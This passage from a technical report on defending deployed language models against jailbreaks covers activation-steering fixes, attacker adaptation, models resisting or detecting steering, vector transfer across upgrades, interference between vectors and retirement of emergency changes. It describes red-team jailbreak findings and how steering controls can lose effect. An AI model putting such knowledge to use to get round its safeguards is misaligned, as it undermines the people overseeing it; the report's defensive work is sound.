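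The argument for responding quickly is that each fix makes the next jailbreak harder to find and shortens the time for which it is useful, even if no defence is unbreakable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, has measured how hard jailbreaks are to find. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its experts found jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Davies, who leads AISI's team of test attackers, credits work on safeguards, since a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team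 had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

A simple model shows how search time and response time combine. Suppose an attacker needs S hours to find a jailbreak, the provider blocks it R hours after its first use, and the attacker then starts looking for another. The share of time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

R / (S + R)

If S is 10 minutes and R is 24 hours, the share is 99%. Raising S to seven hours only reduces the share to 77%. If the provider also cuts R to one hour, it falls to 12.5%. Making jailbreaking harder and responding faster therefore help much more together than either does alone.

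Even 24 hours may be fast enough for some kinds of misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a developer that fixes vulnerabilities once a day. An attacker might get only a few useful answers in that time, because the rest of the project happens away from the model. But R includes the time to notice the jailbreak, and the provider may never notice one that a careful attacker keeps private. Peng and colleagues suggest paying people to report jailbreaks, and they expect monitoring to work best if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use techniques similar to those of real attackers. The argument is convincing for jailbreaks that spread publicly but weak against a skilled attacker who needs only one answer.

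Replaying the original attack won't reveal this kind of decay, because the defence may keep blocking it for years. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate which jailbreaks people would try each day, and new ones repeatedly came to dominate the sample. The clearest sign of adaptation is that testers' new attacks succeed more often while the old ones still fail. A provider therefore has to keep adding new attacks to its test set and break down the results by the date of each attack.

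### Models that counteract steering

A steering vector could also lose its effect without any attacker. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering works only within a range of strengths, because the model recovers if the steering is too weak and its abilities break down if the steering is too strong. The post predicts that this range will narrow as models improve, until no strength works.

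Models sometimes recover from steering while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain ordinary tasks, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic, such as cooking. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with phrases such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It restarted in 7.4% of answers and gave a better answer after restarting in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart.

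The restart seems to come mostly from the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the same off-topic opening, it restarted more often than the steered one. After a restart, the steered model's continuation scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length and 8.7 when they supplied none. Something beyond the presence of relevant text helped the model stay on topic, but the researchers could not determine what.

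They also found that telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%. Many providers give their agents similar instructions, which could weaken the effect of a vector that changes the content of answers.

Some models can also report that researchers have altered their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Detection rates depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when it was first given a document arguing that such introspection is possible. Rates also vary by concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B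 detected 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time and the others less often.

Detecting a vector doesn't enable a model to resist it, though. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report steering, and the best detected 95.5% of injected vectors with no false alarms. When they steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the intended wrong answer more often than the original models did, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering made the original models write nonsense, which didn't count as the intended answer, while the trained models stayed fluent.

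The blog post's own evidence for a narrowing window is a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author tried to steer them into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl, and used five simple coding questions to check that they still worked. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at some steering strengths that left their coding largely intact. The largest models became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend with size.

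The word "soon" in the title is a guess based on a comparison with models' ability to recognise when someone is testing them, which grew from first signs into a serious problem in about a year and a half. The estimate doesn't come from this experiment, and nobody has measured a similar trend for resistance to steering.

The best reply is that a well-known fact is an unusually hard target for steering. The experiment's author agrees that this probably explains much of the difficulty, and suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly. Commenters pointed out that the experiment used the simplest version of steering, and suggested steering more layers and asking more varied questions. Refusal is easier to steer towards because safety training has already taught the model to refuse, and a short refusal leaves little text in which to recover from the steering. Jailbreak Antidote reduced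 attack success to zero on Llama 3 70B, a close relative of the model that recovered most often in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, though those tests didn't include steering towards refusal.

One concern is that steering may keep working only because researchers keep finding better methods, in which case anyone who relies on it depends on that continuing. This is a good reason to retest a steering vector on every new model. In live traffic, a provider can look for answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, and for phrases such as "wait, that's not right". If either became more common among steered answers, that would suggest the model is recovering from the steering.

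### When the model changes

A steering vector's effect depends on the model's weights. Two models trained separately can represent refusal in unrelated directions, so a vector made for an old model may do nothing useful in a new one. The software will still add the vector if both models' activations have the same number of dimensions, and will stop with an error if they don't.

A fine-tuned model usually differs less from the original than a newly trained model does. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the refusal direction so that its cosine similarity to the old steering vector is 0.8. Shifting the activation by 2 along the old vector then moves it 1.6 along the new refusal direction and 1.2 perpendicular to it (1.6² + 1.2² = 2²). The old vector still works, but less strongly, and the perpendicular part may affect other behaviour.

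In experiments, steering vectors have transferred to some extent between closely related models. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), persona vectors for Llama 2 7B also worked on Vicuna 7B and a Chinese version, both fine-tuned from Llama 2. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same model. In most cases, the swapped vectors gave a model a worthwhile part of the gain it got from its own. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes carrying a vector v from a small model to a larger one in the same family by computing Av + p, where researchers fit the matrix A and the offset p to activations from both models.

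None of these experiments tested whether a refusal vector still stops jailbreaks after an upgrade. Computing a new vector takes minutes once the examples exist, so there is little reason to keep using an old one.

After an upgrade, the provider should first run the attack on the new model without steering, because the new model may already refuse. If the attack works, the provider runs the stored example prompts through the new model, computes a new vector and chooses its layer, token positions and strength again. It also has to retrain any probe, reset the gate's threshold and repeat the tests for side effects. A method that uses a sparse autoencoder needs one for the new model. The example prompts, the attacks and the harmless comparison requests carry over, so they are more useful in the long run than the vector.

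An outdated vector usually causes a sudden change on the day of the model upgrade, whereas attackers tend to weaken a defence gradually. The provider can avoid using outdated vectors by having the serving engine reject any vector whose recorded model version doesn't match the current one. A gate can become outdated even if the model stays the same. For example, if the museum opens an exhibition about owls, many more harmless questions will resemble the story trick, and false alarms will rise.

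### When several vectors are live

Each emergency may leave another vector behind, and two vectors affect each other unless they are at right angles. Let v₁ push towards refusal and v₂ towards a friendlier tone, both with length 1 and applied at the same layer, and let c be their cosine similarity. Adding α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ moves the activation along v₁ by

α₁ + cα₂

With α₁ = 2, α₂ = 1.5 and c = −0.5, the result is 1.25 instead of 2, so the friendlier tone cancels more than a third of the push towards refusal. With c = 0.5, the result would be 2.75, and the museum's assistant might start refusing ordinary questions.

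The provider can correct for this by raising both strengths. In the first case, α₁ = 3.67 and α₂ = 3.33 restore the intended pushes of 2 and 1.5. But the length of the total push rises from 1.8 to 3.5, which is closer to the point where the text breaks down. This increase is larger when the two vectors oppose each other more directly.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) measured this interference on Llama 2 7B in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They wanted an assistant that was warm but not sycophantic, two traits with similar directions. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered the model's sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but also lowered its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector brought warmth back only to 30. Their own method, which gives each vector its own axis and sets both coordinates at once, raised warmth to 43, still below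 the original 61.5. The researchers suspect that some of their examples showed both traits, in which case no geometric correction could fully separate the two.

Two vectors that point in similar directions can also interfere with each other. Ogasawara and colleagues found that, for a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.87, adding the second vector halved the peak effect of the first, apparently because the combined steering was too strong.

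In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), merging several vectors into one mostly failed, while adding them at different places in the model worked better. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simple sum goes wrong when vectors pointing in opposing directions cancel or when a long vector outweighs a short one. In its tests, some vectors were up to 2.8 times as long as others at the same layer.

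The paper introducing ORBIT, a training-free alternative to steering by simple addition, measures success with a score that is positive only if every trait improves. ORBIT turns the activation towards a combined target without changing its length, and only at tokens that oppose at least one of the traits. When Llama 3.2 3B was steered towards different tones of conversation, addition scored 2.52 with one tone, 0.44 with two and −0.13 with three. ORBIT scored 2.76, 0.81 and 0.02, so it also lost nearly all of its benefit by the third tone. It did better on personality traits, scoring 0.99 with three, compared with 0.11 for addition.

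Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, 2026) had more success with simple addition. They combined vectors for the language of the answer, brevity and compliance with harmful requests on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Pairs of vectors worked when each was added at its own best layer, and combining all three partly worked. The vectors were nearly at right angles, which probably explains much of the difference from the other studies. They also found that combinations became less reliable as the cosine similarity between the vectors rose.

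Steering vectors can interfere with each other, so a provider should compute the cosine similarity between a new vector and every live one. If two overlap, it should apply them at different layers, provided both still work there. It should also test the new vector with the others switched on. Five vectors with separate gates can be active in 31 combinations, too many to test thoroughly in an emergency, so the provider should limit how many stay live. If an old attack starts working again on the day an unrelated vector goes live, the provider should check for interference first.

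### Retiring a change

Every change should have an expiry date. Once an emergency change has passed its first full review, a reasonable choice is 90 days or the next model upgrade, whichever comes first. On that date, a named person should decide whether to keep the change. If it switched off automatically, an attack could start working again without anyone noticing.

Before that decision, the provider tests the model with the change switched off and all the others left on. It does this on a test copy, so that no attacker gets access to an undefended model. The test uses the original attack, newer variants and ordinary requests. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below 1%. Comparing the results with those for the live configuration gives four cases:

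| Attack success, change off | Attack success, change on | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model or another safeguard now stops the attack | Remove the change |
| High | Low | The change is still needed | Renew it, or replace it with training or a classifier |
| High | High | Attackers have adapted, or the vector no longer suits the model | Rebuild it or use another method |
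| Low | High | The change now weakens another safeguard | Remove it immediately |

Renewing the steering change makes sense when it causes few needless refusals and a new model is due soon. If the provider expects to need the behaviour for longer, a classifier is often better, since it works separately from the main model and can be kept when that model is upgraded. Anthropic used a classifier for its lasting fix to Fable 5. Training the behaviour into the main model makes more sense when the model should give a different answer rather than have a filter block the old one. Training also removes the need to steer each request, but it is harder to undo.

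One way to train the change into the model is to collect answers from the steered model and fine-tune the unsteered one on them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides some evidence that this can work. Models trained on a steered model's output learned a direction aligned with the steering vector within 1,000 training steps, even though the output was only sequences of numbers. This is also a reason to keep answers written under a faulty vector out of the training data, even when they look harmless.

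The trained version needs its own tests, because fine-tuning and steering don't always have the same effect. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that, in a single layer, each can produce some changes that the other can't. Fine-tuning the feed-forward part changes only what that part adds to the activation, while steering after the layer acts on the whole resulting activation.

The provider should switch the vector off for the newly trained model, since the vector and the new training together could cause far more refusals than either alone. It should keep the vector ready for the old model until the new one has completed its staged release, in case of a rollback. It should also keep the attack in the test set permanently. If the story about the bronze owl works again on a later model, the provider can use the stored prompts to build a new vector the same day.
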